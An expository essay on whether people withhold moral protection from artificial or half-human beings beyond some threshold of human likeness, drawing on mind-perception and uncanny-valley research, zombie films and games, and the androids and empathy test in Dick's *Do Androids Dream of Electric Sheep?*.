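# The threshold of human likeness at which people withhold moral protection from artificial beings

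## Moral protection, human likeness and the idea of a threshold

People give a being moral protection when they refrain, or believe they should refrain, from killing, hurting or exploiting it. Humans usually receive this protection, but artificial and half-human beings receive it unevenly. A film hero shoots a walking corpse without regret, while some volunteers in a laboratory refuse to switch off a toy-sized robot that pleads with them. The corpse has a human face and hands, and nobody would mistake the robot for a person, so protection does not seem to depend on outward resemblance alone.

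The link between resemblance and treatment might still hold if there is a threshold, a point on the scale of human likeness at which treatment changes sharply. People would feel free to treat artificial beings below it as they like, but would hold back with those above it. Whether such a threshold exists depends on the definitions of protection and likeness, since both words have several meanings.

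### What people owe and what people do

A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, so they have duties to it for its own sake. This standing is called moral status. Kicking a dog wrongs the dog itself, whereas scratching a parked car wrongs only the car's owner. *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* (De Graaf, Hindriks and Hindriks, 2022) gives the example of animals, which are moral patients because they can suffer. Moral agents are beings that can act rightly or wrongly and answer for it, which a baby cannot yet do even though it is already a moral patient.

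To study how people behave, researchers measure moral inhibition, the reluctance to harm, by refusal, hesitation, guilt or the money a person gives up to avoid doing harm. This reluctance doesn't always match a being's moral status. People may spare a machine that feels nothing or torment an animal that feels a great deal. Counting how many people hesitated in an experiment doesn't establish whether they had a duty to.

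Some philosophers take a social-relational approach, which De Graaf and colleagues describe, in which a robot's moral status depends on how people respond and relate to it, not on its inner properties. The approach is attractive if, as De Graaf and colleagues hold, robots cannot suffer and do not value anything, since their properties then give no ground for rights. But if moral status follows from people's responses, then people who feel nothing for a being can hardly be mistaken about its status. The history of dehumanization (denying a being human qualities, above all the capacity to think or feel) suggests that they can be badly mistaken. A defender might reply that moral status depends on the practice of a whole community, not one person's response, but whole communities have made the same mistake.

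Opinion surveys measure beliefs about what people owe to robots. These beliefs may be wrong, and the people who hold them may not act on them. De Graaf and colleagues asked 439 people online about twenty possible rights for robots. Respondents were more willing to grant robots access to energy and software updates than the right to vote or own property, and their willingness depended on the mental and emotional capacities they thought robots had or would one day have.

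### Looks, behaviour and mind

Human likeness also needs to be divided into types. *A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables* (Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman, 2022) distinguishes physical, behavioural and perceived mental similarity to humans. A film zombie has a damaged human body but very little human behaviour or mind. An android is a robot designed to look as much like a person as possible, often with silicone skin, a wig and eyelashes. Its face may look almost perfectly human while its gestures are stiff, and observers may disagree about whether it has a mind. A chat program has no body, but its sentences can read like a person's.

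The three therefore have no natural order on a single scale of human likeness. The zombie looks far more human than the chat program but converses far less like a human. Anyone who ranks them has already decided how much each ingredient counts. This means that evidence for a threshold in looks is not evidence for a threshold in mind, or vice versa.

In these studies, likeness of mind means the mind that people attribute to a thing, whether or not it has one. Psychologists call this attribution mind perception. Likeness of face is different because researchers can measure a face's proportions.

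### Experience and agency

The best-known survey of mind perception is *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007). The researchers chose thirteen characters, including a baby, a five-year-old girl, a chimpanzee, a dog, a frog, God, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a woman who had recently died, and Kismet, a "sociable" robot that responds to people with its gaze, facial expression and babble. Respondents compared the characters two at a time, marking on a five-point scale which had more of a given capacity. There were eighteen versions of the survey, each covering one capacity, such as feeling pain or making plans. The researchers analysed 2,399 completed surveys.

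They then used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which ratings rise and fall together, and found two dimensions, which they named Experience and Agency. Hunger, fear and pain had the highest loadings on Experience, at 0.97, 0.93 and 0.89 (a loading near 1 means that a capacity follows the dimension almost exactly). Self-control, morality and memory had the highest loadings on Agency, at 0.97, 0.93 and 0.91. Consciousness, which the survey explained as having experiences and being aware of things, loaded almost equally on both, at 0.71 and 0.69.

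Further surveys asked for personal judgments about the same characters. One asked which of two characters it would be more painful to harm, and another asked which would more deserve punishment for causing a person's death. Reluctance to harm a character correlated more with Experience than with Agency, while deserving punishment correlated with Agency.

Wronging a being for its own sake normally requires making things worse for it, and it is hard to see how things could be worse for something that feels nothing. Planning and self-control bear instead on whether a being can be held responsible for what it does. People fiercely protect babies, who can plan almost nothing, but close a chess program without hesitation even though it plans very well.

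Still, the survey supports only a tendency. The correlations run across just thirteen characters, which differ in much besides their minds. The baby, for example, is also small, human and appealing. The harm was imaginary, and respondents came to the survey through links on psychology websites. Most were White and most identified as Christian. People also seem to care about more than Experience. When De Graaf and colleagues asked which reasons for robot rights people found convincing, the answers fell along a dimension of cognition as well as one of compassion.

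### Three shapes a relation could take

Suppose likeness runs from 0 for a toaster to 100 for a human, and protection is the percentage of people who refuse to harm the being. The invented figures below show three ways the two could be related.

| Likeness | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady slope | 10 | 26 | 42 | 58 | 74 | 90 |
| Threshold | 10 | 12 | 14 | 86 | 88 | 90 |
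| Valley | 10 | 30 | 50 | 65 | 20 | 90 |

On the steady slope, every 20 points of likeness add 16 points of protection. A result in which one such step made nearly all the difference would count against it. The threshold has that pattern, because protection rises by 72 points between 40 and 60 points of likeness. A run of beings with intermediate likeness that receive intermediate protection would count against the threshold. In the valley, a being at 80 receives less protection than one at 60, although it is more humanlike. If researchers tested enough beings in that region and found no dip, they would have to reject the valley.

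In practice the shapes are easy to confuse. If five people have sharp thresholds at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, one of them refuses to harm a being at a likeness of 20, two refuse at 40, three at 60, and so on. The group average then rises in a straight line, even though no one's judgment changes gradually. Detecting a threshold therefore requires many judgments from the same person. The valley can be missed if too few levels of likeness are tested. An experimenter who tested only the beings at 20, 60 and 100 would record 30, 65 and 90 in the bottom row of the table and report a slope.

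A claim about a threshold is also only as sound as the scale of human likeness behind it. Stretching the interval between 40 and 60 over a longer distance turns the jump in protection into a gradual rise. A valley, where a more humanlike being receives less protection than a less humanlike one, remains however much the scale is stretched, because the order of the beings stays the same.

### Mori's valley

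The idea of the uncanny valley comes from a short essay that Masahiro Mori, a robotics professor at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, published in a Japanese journal in 1970. The essay attracted little notice for years. According to *An Uncanny Mind* (Kageki, 2012), an interview with Mori, the English phrase "uncanny valley" first appeared in a 1978 book by Jasia Reichardt. The authorised translation of the essay is *The Uncanny Valley* (Mori, 2012).

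Mori proposes that our affinity for a thing rises with its human likeness, falls steeply when the likeness is close but imperfect, and rises again as the thing approaches a healthy human. An industrial robot, which is little more than an arm, is near the start of the curve. A toy robot with a face, two arms and two legs is halfway up the first hill. A realistic prosthetic hand is near the bottom of the valley that follows. It looks real at a glance, but someone who shakes it finds it limp and cold and loses all affinity for it. Mori gives this reaction a negative value, meaning that people recoil from the hand.

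Mori thought that movement exaggerates the whole curve. A factory arm gains some appeal when its gripper moves like a human hand, while a prosthetic hand becomes eerier when its fingers move. He recalled a robot at the 1970 World Exposition in Osaka with 29 pairs of artificial muscles in its face. Its designer said that halving the speed of its smile made the expression creepy instead of happy. Mori also showed death on the graph, as a fall from the human peak to the corpse at the bottom of the valley for still things. He placed the living dead in the deeper valley for moving things.

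These last examples make the horizontal axis somewhat unclear. A fresh corpse has an entirely human shape, and people may shrink from it because it reminds them of death or disease, not because the likeness is imperfect. Mori guessed that the eerie feeling is part of a self-preservation instinct that guards against nearby dangers, such as corpses and members of other species, though he admitted that he had not yet considered the question deeply. He based his curve on his own observation, without measurements.

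Two meta-analyses (statistical poolings of earlier studies) have since appeared to contradict each other on the uncanny valley. *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley* (Mara, Appel and Gnambs, 2022) pooled 49 studies with 3,556 participants, all of whom had rated actual robots, in person or in pictures and videos, on the same questionnaire for human likeness and likeability. Liking rose with likeness and then levelled off at about three quarters of the scale. The analysis found no drop in liking, but it could hardly have found one, because average likeness ratings above 3.5 out of 5 were almost entirely missing. A third of the ratings also concerned a single model, the small humanoid NAO, and the samples were small, with a median of 21 people. Mara and colleagues concluded that the data neither confirm nor reject the valley. Movement made robots seem more human but no more or less likeable,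 against Mori's expectation, although only 19 of the 131 ratings were of robots that stood still.

Diel and colleagues included a wider range of faces, some of them computer-generated, blended or deliberately distorted. Across 72 studies they found a large effect, with a Hedges' g of 1.01, meaning that the average reactions being compared differed by about one standard deviation. Distorted faces produced the largest effect, at 1.46, and blends of two images a smaller one, at 0.94. These effect sizes show that some human-looking things put people off, but not how reactions change across the full range from machine to human. A face with misplaced eyes, for example, is perhaps better described as a damaged human face than as the next step in human likeness after a toy robot. Diel and colleagues also list studies that found other patterns, including affinity that simply rose with likeness and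 no difference between reactions to androids and to humans.

It seems safe to say that near-human faces can repel people, but not that robots in general fall into a valley as they become more human. Even a well-established valley would not show whether people withhold protection, because Mori's vertical axis is affinity, and people can dislike a thing and still refuse to hurt it. Laakasuo (2023) examined a "moral uncanny valley" in *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, following earlier work with colleagues, but the term concerns how people judge robots' decisions, not whether people protect robots.

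A link between eeriness and protection would most plausibly depend on mind perception. Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, propose that things unnerve us when they violate our expectations about experience. We expect humans to feel and machines not to, so a robot that seems to feel and a person who seems not to should both disturb us. Wang, Cheong and colleagues, in *The Uncanny Valley Phenomenon and the Temporal Dynamics of Face Animacy Perception*, contrast the explanation that viewers attribute a mind to an eerie android with the explanation that they stop attributing one to it. The two explanations have much the same implications for liking but opposite implications for protection. If an android is eerie because viewers have begun to credit it with feelings, they should become more reluctant to harm it. If it is eerie because they first took it for a person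 and then stopped seeing it as having a mind, their reluctance should fall along with their liking.

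## Zombies in film and fiction: a human body without its mind

The zombie in modern horror films has the face, clothes and sometimes the wedding ring of someone the survivors knew, yet audiences think no worse of the survivors for shooting it in the head.

The philosophical zombie is an imagined exact copy of a human, except that it feels nothing. Film zombies, by contrast, rot, shuffle and moan, so anyone can tell them from the living at close range. Their stories rarely make clear whether they feel anything.

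### Romero's zombies

The earliest film zombies were victims. According to Philosophy in Film's *10 Philosophical Zombie Films About More Than Survival*, those in *White Zombie* (1932) are living people who have lost their will and work as slaves in a Haitian sugar mill. George A. Romero created the modern version in *Night of the Living Dead* (1968), in which the recently dead rise and eat the living. A woman barricaded in a farmhouse with other survivors finds that her young daughter has died and risen. She cannot bring herself to fight the girl, who kills her with a trowel.

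By the next morning armed men are crossing the fields and shooting the dead as if clearing vermin. They see Ben, the last survivor in the house, and shoot him as well. Ben is Black and the men are white, and Philosophy in Film leaves open whether they mistake him for one of the dead or simply treat him as another target. If it is a mistake, it is possible only because the dead look so much like the living. The men fire because of what they believe about the figure in the house, and they can tell very little from its shape at that distance.

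A clearer example is *Dawn of the Dead* (1978), in which Roger, bitten by a zombie, asks his friend Peter not to shoot him until Peter is sure that he is coming back. Peter waits beside the body with a gun and fires when Roger rises. Roger's face has hardly changed since he died, so the sharp threshold at which Peter becomes willing to shoot him is not one of appearance.

Four features of Romero's zombies could explain why people withhold moral protection from them. Their minds are gone, so they cannot speak or recognise their own children. Nobody expects those minds to return. They attack, and their bite is fatal. Finally, the survivors no longer count them as members of the family or the community. In *The Undead Gourmet*, Riley describes how characters in these films struggle with guilt before killing a zombie that used to be a relative, and assure themselves that the relative is now an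 empty shell. He also cites Hamish Thompson, another writer on zombies and philosophy, who suggests that because we have never known our friends apart from their bodies, it is hard to be confident that a friend has gone while the body is still walking about.

The four features occur together in most zombies, so it is impossible to say which one matters. Romero began to separate them in *Day of the Dead* (1985). In an underground bunker, a scientist named Logan keeps a zombie he calls Bub on a chain and trains him with rewards. Bub remembers how to load a pistol and leaf through a book, and he salutes an army officer. When he finds Logan shot dead, he howls, then goes after the captain who did it and shoots him. Audiences take Bub's side because he shows signs of memory and attachment. His looks can hardly be the reason, since his face is as grey and damaged as those of the zombies around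 him.

### The argument that killing a zombie wrongs no one

The usual attitude to zombies can be set out as an argument:

1. An act can wrong a being only if that being is a moral patient.
2. Only a being that can feel, or will be able to feel, is a moral patient.
3. A zombie feels nothing and never will.
4. The person whose body it was has died, and destroying the body does not wrong that person.
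5. Destroying the body does not wrong anyone else, such as the family.
6. Therefore, killing a zombie wrongs no one.

The first premise only restates what a moral patient is. Corwin's *Do Zombies Deserve Ethical Consideration?* draws on the philosopher Peter Singer for its premise about feeling. Singer holds that a being must be capable of suffering or enjoyment to have interests. The words "or will be able to feel" cover patients under anaesthetic, whom a surgeon can wrong even while they feel nothing. Because of these words, the permanence of the zombie's condition matters as much as the condition itself.

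Corwin contrasts Singer with Paul Taylor, an environmental philosopher who holds that every living thing, whether or not it can feel, has a good of its own and so deserves respect. More sunlight is good for a tree, for example, although the tree feels nothing. Corwin extends this worth to zombies, and anyone who agrees needs a justification for killing them other than that they feel nothing.

The claim that a zombie feels nothing is the weakest part of the argument. Corwin takes it from Max Brooks's *The Zombie Survival Guide*, in which a virus kills its host and turns part of the brain into a new organ that moves the body and cannot feel pain. This is true of Brooks's zombies because he invented them that way. Corwin also claims that zombies lack a nervous system, which is hard to reconcile with an organ that controls the body through the old brain.

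Films seldom come with such a guarantee. The Laboratorium blog post *Zombie Philosophy* points out that film zombies seem to want something, can tell the living from the undead and can get past small obstacles. These abilities put them on a level with many animals, whose moral status is disputed. In Gray and colleagues' survey of mind perception, hunger was the capacity most closely tied to Experience, and every zombie appears to have it. A defender of the argument could reply that a zombie eats without feeling hungry, as a fire consumes wood. Zombies' indifference to losing an arm supports this reply by suggesting that they feel no pain, but it doesn't settle whether they feel anything else.

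Moral standing may also come in degrees rather than being all or nothing. McBain (2016), in *Should I Let My Zombie-Wife Eat My Brains?*, approaches the killing of zombies by considering how much moral standing they have. On such a view, a zombie with a faint capacity to feel might have a claim to a quick death and to freedom from torment, even if its life counted for much less than a human's. The conclusion that killing it wrongs no one would then be false, though killing it might still be the right thing to do.

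### Respect for the dead

One objection to the argument is that most people think it wrong to mutilate an ordinary corpse for amusement, even though a corpse feels nothing and never will. One explanation is that people have wishes about what happens to their bodies, and ignoring those wishes wrongs them even after death. Another is that the family suffers. If either is correct, the argument's assumption that what happens to the body can wrong neither the dead person nor anyone else is false.

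Respect for the dead can allow a body to be destroyed. Cremation destroys it completely, and is respectful when the dead person wanted it. Roger similarly agreed to what Peter did. Many people would presumably rather be shot than spend years eating other people, so respect for the dead often favours killing the zombie. But it rules out treating the body with contempt. In Romero's *Land of the Dead* (2005), as Riley describes, the living string zombies up as targets and torment them with cream pies. Even a viewer who is certain that zombies feel nothing has grounds to object to that.

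In this case, people protect the body because of its history. Nobody would owe a funeral to a wax figure with Roger's face, even though it would look more like him than his rotting corpse does.

Corwin compares the zombie to a patient with no brain function whose body is kept going by a machine. The comparison is useful because there are settled practices for such patients. Doctors may switch off the machine, but they may not shoot at the patient for practice. Corwin goes much further and concludes that these patients are outside moral consideration altogether. That conclusion conflicts with the settled practices, which is a good reason to doubt the argument that leads to it.

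Riley reports that the philosopher Dale Jacquette has a different worry. Jacquette thinks that killing zombies would harden people to violence against humans because zombies look so much like humans. Riley finds the same idea in the comic *The Walking Dead*, in which a boy who has grown up amid routine killing stabs his twin brother for no reason. The comic isn't evidence that this would happen. But if Jacquette is right, people have a reason not to kill a humanlike being even when it has no moral claim on them, because killing it would harden them to violence against humans.

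### Self-defence

A scene in which the hero kills a charging zombie is not evidence of whether the zombie has moral status, because self-defence permits people to kill even an attacker who is a full moral patient. On most views, this includes an attacker who is not to blame, such as a man whom someone has drugged into a frenzy. The usual conditions are that the danger is imminent and that nothing milder will stop it.

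If a zombie is stuck behind a strong fence and no longer poses a danger, self-defence doesn't justify killing it, but the argument that killing it wrongs no one still applies. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Is It Immoral To Kill a Zombie?*, a spokesperson for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention could think of no scenario in which the agency would recommend killing zombies, and pointed instead to quarantine and changes in behaviour. Where quarantine works, people can no longer justify killing zombies as self-defence.

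Riley thinks people may simply destroy zombies only if the zombies are both an overwhelming threat and unaware. He compares them to wolves. A farmer may kill a wolf that menaces the livestock but should not set out to exterminate wolves, and hunting down every zombie might be the same error. The comparison helps only if zombies, like wolves, can suffer or have lives to lose. If neither is true of them, destroying them is more like clearing landmines, and it is hard to see why the threat has to be immediate.

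Riley's position is more convincing for zombies that are at all aware. He holds that it is unethical to seek out and kill all of them if they have "even some semblance of internal motivation". Motivation is perhaps the wrong test, since a chess program also pursues a goal. But a creature like Bub, who seems to grieve, gives people reason to suspect that he has feelings, and that suspicion may be enough to forbid killing for sport or convenience.

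### Stories that change the zombie

Later writers, and one important earlier one, changed the zombie in ways that informally test the four features. Their stories show which changes a writer can rely on to make killing a zombie look like murder. They are not experiments, since a writer chooses the actors, the music and the outcome, and nobody measured the audience's sympathy.

In *Fido* (2006), a company fits zombies with electronic collars that keep them docile, and the townspeople then exploit them as gardeners and servants. Philosophy in Film notes that the owners can still destroy them when they become inconvenient. Only a boy who has grown fond of his family's zombie, Fido, treats him as a person. Danger may explain why people kill zombies, but removing it doesn't by itself lead anyone to see them as moral patients.

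In the second season of the television series *The Walking Dead* (2011), the characters disagree about whether a zombie's mind might return. Hershel Greene, a vet, keeps zombies locked in his barn, including his wife and stepson. He believes that they are sick and that someone may find a cure. The survivors camping on his farm believe that they are dead. One survivor breaks the lock, and the group shoots the zombies as they stumble out. Hershel and the survivors see the same bodies and the same behaviour, but they disagree because they make different predictions. Nothing in the series supports Hershel's prediction, but if a cure had been likely, the shooting would have been a massacre of patients.

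The last to leave the barn is Sophia, a girl from the survivors' group they have been searching for for days, and they stop firing. She is as dead and as dangerous as the others, and the survivors have no more hope of a cure for her than they had for Hershel's wife. Their leader eventually shoots her, but the pause suggests that belonging to the group can hold people back when every other reason for restraint has gone.

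In the BBC series *In the Flesh* (2013), medical treatment restores the minds of zombies. Kieren Walker returns to his village able to think and talk as he did before he died, and he is no longer aggressive. He takes regular injections, wears make-up and contact lenses to hide his pale skin and strange eyes, and is tormented by memories of having killed. Many villagers still refuse to accept people like him, and the leader of the local militia shoots a treated woman in the street. For these villagers, being an outsider is enough reason to withhold protection. The make-up suggests that looks matter too, since the treated have to pass as living before their neighbours will tolerate them. The film *The Cured* (2017) has a similar premise, and Philosophy in Film describes the surveillance and employment discrimination that its recovered people face.

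*In the Flesh* also casts doubt on killings that seemed harmless at the time. Before the treatment existed, villagers who shot the dead in self-defence could not have known that their attackers might recover. They were not to blame, but they had killed people who could have come home. The argument for killing zombies depends on correctly predicting that their minds will never return.

In the film *Warm Bodies* (2013), the zombie has a mind from the start. R, a young zombie, narrates his own thoughts, falls in love with a living woman and slowly comes back to life, although he has killed and eaten her boyfriend. Other zombies begin to recover with him. The enemies are the "Boneys", skeletal zombies who are too far gone to recover, and the living and the recovering zombies kill them together without regret. Moral protection now extends to zombies who can recover, but not to the Boneys. R is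 also much better looking than the Boneys, so it is unclear how much of the audience's sympathy depends on his ability to recover and how much on his looks.

Richard Matheson's novel *I Am Legend* (1954), which influenced Romero, has vampires instead of zombies. Robert Neville, apparently the last human alive, spends his days driving stakes through them as they sleep. He later learns that some of those he killed were infected but living people who could still think, and that others like them have found a drug to control the infection and are building a new society. They capture him and condemn him to death. They see him as a monster who kills people in their sleep. Neville, the only fully human character left, is now the outsider. Whether someone counts as "one of us" depends on who is judging, so group membership may explain whom people spare, but it cannot show who deserves to be spared.

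### Harmfulness and perceived mind

Experiments give some support to the idea that people grant less moral protection to dangerous beings, independently of the minds they attribute to them. *Cruel nature* (Piazza, Landy and Goodwin, 2014) reports four studies about animals. People attributed less moral standing to animals with a harmful disposition, and this effect was separate from how intelligent they thought the animals were and how much they thought the animals could feel. The effect came from the disposition itself and hardly at all from the animal's ability to act on it. It mainly reflected concern for human welfare.

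If the same holds for zombies, restraining them with a chain or a fence should do little to raise their moral standing, because they would still want to eat people. This fits the townspeople in *Fido*, who keep treating the collared zombies as things. It also fits the stories in which sympathy grows as the craving fades. However, Piazza and colleagues studied people's judgments about animals, so their result is only a prediction about zombies and robots.

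Harmful behaviour may also affect whether people see a mind, but two theories disagree about how. According to moral typecasting theory, people see anyone who does something good or bad as an agent who can plan and act, so an attacking robot should seem to have more of a mind. According to the dehumanization account, people deny mental capacities to those who do harm. Swiderska and Küster (2020), in *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents*, tested both theories in three experiments. Participants rated a robot's agency, experience and consciousness on seven-point scales.

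In the first study, 125 people read about a caregiver robot and an old man who trips. The robot either attacked him or failed to support him. Readers attributed less agency and consciousness to the attacking robot than to the one that failed to help, but no less experience. They gave both robots low ratings for acting on purpose, 2.86 for the attack and 2.40 for the failure to help. The difference was not statistically significant, so the story had not made it clear that the attack was deliberate.

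In the second experiment, 112 people saw pictures of a robot that swung a club at the man, reached out to him or did nothing. This time the ratings of agency and consciousness did not differ reliably. The helpful robot scored higher on experience, at 3.39, than the attacker at 2.67 or the passive robot at 2.42. The attacker scored no lower than the passive robot, which suggests that helping increased the robot's apparent mind and attacking did not reduce it. Swiderska and Küster also suggest that viewers may have read fear for the man into the helpful robot's expression.

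The third experiment produced the strongest result. In it, 129 people watched short animations in which a robot or a human either kicked an elderly man in the back or ran to him as he fell and knelt beside him. Viewers rated the attacker lower than the helper on agency, experience and consciousness, with the largest difference in agency. There was no sign that these differences were larger for robots than for humans. The experiment had no neutral figure, so it cannot show whether cruelty lowers the ratings or kindness raises them.

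Together, the experiments are evidence against the idea that an attack makes a robot seem to have more of a mind. They are weaker evidence that an attack makes it seem to have less of one. They did not measure reluctance to harm the robot or beliefs about what people owe it. Swiderska and Küster do cite Khamitov, Rotman and Piazza (2016), who found that people saw malevolent agents as less worthy of moral consideration, partly because they attributed less agency to them.

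This matters because the argument about zombies treats their lack of a mind and their attacks as separate features. If fear makes people see less of a mind in whatever is attacking them, survivors are poor judges of whether zombies feel. People may also see more of a mind in a zombie when it is the victim. Swiderska and Küster describe work by Ward, Olsen and Wegner (2013), in which participants attributed more mind to a corpse when someone had deliberately harmed it. Romero may have relied on a similar effect in *Land of the Dead*, where the living torment zombies who pose no immediate threat.

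### Guilt in video games

Researchers can use video games to change the target of violence and measure how players feel afterwards. In *Effect of opponent type on moral emotions* (Lin, 2011), participants played shooting games against human or monstrous opponents. Those who shot monsters felt less guilt and shame, enjoyed the game more and judged their character's actions as more justified.

In their first experiment, Hartmann and Vorderer (2010), in *It's Okay to Shoot a Character*, found that players felt no less guilty when their opponents looked nonhuman or were blameworthy. This weakens the apparent evidence that people feel freer to harm things that are less human. The reason for fighting did affect guilt in the second experiment, which Kjeldgaard-Christiansen (2019) describes in *A Conceptual Critique of the Use of Moral Disengagement Theory*. Players saw a film of a camp where paramilitaries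 tortured and murdered innocent people, then played either a United Nations soldier attacking the camp or a paramilitary defending it. Those fighting to end the torture felt less guilty than those defending the camp.

The findings may be compatible, because monsters in games tend to differ from humans in more than looks. They are often also mindless, predatory and impossible to negotiate with, and any of these traits could reduce guilt. Lin's comparison cannot separate the effects of these traits from that of appearance, whereas Hartmann and Vorderer tried to vary appearance alone and found no effect. Appearance may still have some influence, since their change might have been too small to matter.

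Lin, like Hartmann and Vorderer, explains guilt-free violence as moral disengagement, in which people redescribe a wrong act so that their conscience no longer stops them. Kjeldgaard-Christiansen objects that the zombies in a game such as *Left 4 Dead* simply are unfeeling attackers, so a player who shoots one has no wrongdoing to hide and no scruples to suppress. This seems right about most game zombies, so a lack of guilt about shooting them is poor evidence of callousness. It is less convincing about Romero's films, where a mother hesitates because the zombie in front of her has her daughter's face.

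Hartmann notes that many players report unease about certain fictional acts, such as shooting innocent children. The lack of guilt therefore can't be put down to the fact that nothing in a game is real. Players' perception of a character seems to matter more than how its designers drew it. In *Rational Versus Intuitive Processing*, an experiment with 94 participants, Krcmar and Eden found that perceiving a "human essence" in game characters was a significant factor in guilt.

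In *DayZ*, an online survival game set among zombies, players also meet survivors controlled by strangers. A player whose character dies loses everything gained so far, so killing a survivor, unlike killing a zombie, causes a loss that a real person will mind. Carter and colleagues analysed 250 responses about the game and found pronounced guilt and moral anguish over killing other players' characters.

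## Androids in Philip K. Dick and Blade Runner: killing those who fail an empathy test

The androids in Philip K. Dick's novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968) look, talk and reason like people, but the police kill any they identify. A rule based on looks or intelligence would protect androids and humans equally, so the authorities draw the line at empathy, the capacity to feel for others.

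### The world of the novel

A nuclear war has covered the Earth in radioactive dust. To encourage the survivors to move to Mars and other colonies, the government gives each emigrant a free android servant, which is a living organism. Sims explains in *The Dangers of Individualism and the Human Relationship to Technology* that an android occasionally kills its owner and flees to Earth, where police bounty hunters track it down. Rick Deckard, a bounty hunter in San Francisco, has orders to kill six of these fugitives. Their new type of brain, the Nexus-6, makes them more intelligent than many humans.

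The dust has also wiped out most animals. Owning one is a moral duty and a status symbol, and people who can't afford a real animal keep an electric copy, as Deckard does with his sheep. Most people follow Mercerism, a religion whose believers grip the handles of an "empathy box" and share the pain of Wilbur Mercer, an old man who climbs a hill while unseen attackers throw stones at him. They also feel the emotions of everyone else holding the handles at that moment, but androids cannot share in the experience.

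Humans have ranks too. People damaged by the radiation become "specials", whom the government bars from emigrating. Officially, specials are hardly part of mankind any more, but nobody hunts them.

### How the test works

Deckard identifies androids with the Voigt-Kampff test (Voight-Kampff in the film). He sticks a small wired disc to the suspect's cheek to measure the widening of blood vessels that causes blushing, and shines a narrow beam of light into one eye to detect tiny changes in the eye muscles. He then describes situations, such as a wasp crawling on the suspect's wrist or guests at a banquet eating boiled dog, and asks for a reaction. Most of the situations involve harm to animals, which people in the novel find shocking.

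Deckard pays little attention to the suspect's words and watches two dials that show how strongly and how soon the body reacts. The theory is that a human's first emotional response is involuntary, while an android needs a fraction of a second to imitate one. When he tests Rachael Rosen, the androids' manufacturer passes her off as a human who grew up isolated on a spaceship and never learned ordinary empathy. Deckard then remarks that his briefcase is genuine human babyhide. She responds with horror, but the needles move a moment too late, and he knows that she is an android.

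When a fugitive fails the empathy test, Deckard may kill it at once, without a trial, and he earns a thousand dollars for each kill. A laboratory can confirm the result from bone marrow, but Sims notes that a court ruling against self-incrimination prevents the police from forcing anyone to take the bone marrow test. Confirmation may therefore come only after the killing.

The police call killing an android "retiring" it, a word that suits a machine at the end of its service. Anyone who uses the word this way has already assumed that an android is equipment.

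The literary critic Galvan, in *Entering the Posthuman Collective*, objects that the test's situations are too ordinary to upset most people outside the novel. She quotes another critic, Judith Kerman, who thinks indifference to these situations would not distinguish androids from modern Americans. The test also depends on a shared language. Luba Luft, an android posing as a German opera singer, asks what a wasp is and confuses Currier, the printmaker, with curry, until Deckard cannot get a usable answer. The dials record involuntary reactions rather than opinions, but a suspect's body can react to a stag's head on a wall only if she has learned to find it shocking, so the test partly measures upbringing.

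### The rule as an argument

The hunters' practice depends on an argument that no character sets out in full:

1. Only a being that can feel for others has a claim to protection.
2. Androids cannot feel for others.
3. Therefore, androids have no claim to protection, and a hunter may kill them.

The word "only" is essential because if empathy were just one way to qualify for protection, androids might still qualify through another, such as the ability to suffer.

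Deckard also justifies killing androids by Mercer's rule that his followers may kill "the Killers". Sims points out that believers decide for themselves who the Killers are, and Deckard thinks an android that has murdered its owner is a clear example. But this justification would apply equally to a human murderer, so it cannot explain why androids get no trial.

The best evidence that androids lack empathy is a scene in which they mutilate a spider. Three of the fugitives are hiding with John Isidore, a special who found the living spider and treasures it. One of them, Pris, wonders whether it needs eight legs and snips some off with scissors. When it stops walking, Roy Baty holds a flame near it to make it move. They seem curious rather than malicious, and Isidore's distress means nothing to them. Isidore drowns the spider to end its suffering.

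But some of the androids appear to care about one another. Rachael tells Deckard that one of his victims had been her close friend for almost two years. Barlow (1991), in *Victimized Victimizers*, points to Roy's cry of anguish when Deckard shoots Roy's wife. Roy had also experimented with drugs, hoping to give androids a shared experience like Mercerism. After Deckard has killed the last fugitives, Rachael pushes his goat off a roof. Galvan cites N. Katherine Hayles, who argues that Rachael's motive must be jealousy or revenge for her friends, and that neither fits the official view that androids feel nothing.

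Jealousy is not empathy, and a sceptic could dismiss all of this as imitation, but dismissing every sign of feeling in an android makes the second premise impossible to test. It seems more likely that these androids care about a few of their own kind but not about spiders, which was also true of many humans before the war. Sims suggests that androids might learn empathy if people first treated them as worthy of it.

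### Patients, hunters and animals

Deckard's superior, Inspector Bryant, warns him that psychiatrists in Leningrad believe a small group of schizoid and schizophrenic patients could fail the test because of "flattened affect", a reduced emotional response. A hunter might kill such a patient and discover the mistake only from a bone marrow test.

Calling it a mistake to kill a patient who lacks empathy undermines the premise that empathy earns protection, because such a patient would have had no protection to lose. Bryant's worry makes sense only if he thinks that protection depends on being human and that the test is just a way to detect who is human. Someone would then have to explain why a difference in bone marrow matters so much.

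Another hunter, Phil Resch, kills so readily that Deckard suspects him of being an android. He shoots Luba Luft in a museum lift after she taunts him with the same suspicion. Yet Resch passes the test, and he is devoted to his pet squirrel. Deckard decides that Resch lacks empathy for androids, which the test misses because it includes no questions about them. Both men think that people could not defend themselves if they felt for androids as they do for animals. The test therefore measures empathy only towards beings that society already protects, such as animals, so Resch can pass it while feeling nothing for androids.

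Animals are an even clearer exception to the rule. Dick's narrator says that empathy would be useless to a spider and would make a cat starve, since a predator that felt for its prey could not eat. Yet living animals are among the most carefully protected beings in the novel, even though the first premise would let people do what they like to Isidore's spider. People cherish even fake animals, as Barlow observes, while they destroy androids. In the last chapter, Deckard's wife, Iran, arranges to look after an electric toad.

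Isidore has more empathy than almost anyone else in the book. He keeps sheltering the androids after he learns what they are, remarking that people don't treat him very well either. Yet he ranks far below Resch, though the society in the novel praises empathy, because it doesn't rank people by it.

### Why a lack of empathy should cost anyone protection

Outside the novel, killing someone who lacks empathy is still murder. Newborn babies cannot yet understand what anyone else feels, and some adults with brain damage, advanced dementia or severe psychopathy feel little for others.

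One defence of the rule exempts babies because they will develop empathy later. This does not protect an adult who has permanently lost empathy through brain damage, and androids might also develop empathy later. Another defence appeals to reciprocity, the idea that people owe restraint only to those who can return it. But a person who feels no empathy can still return restraint by following the rules.

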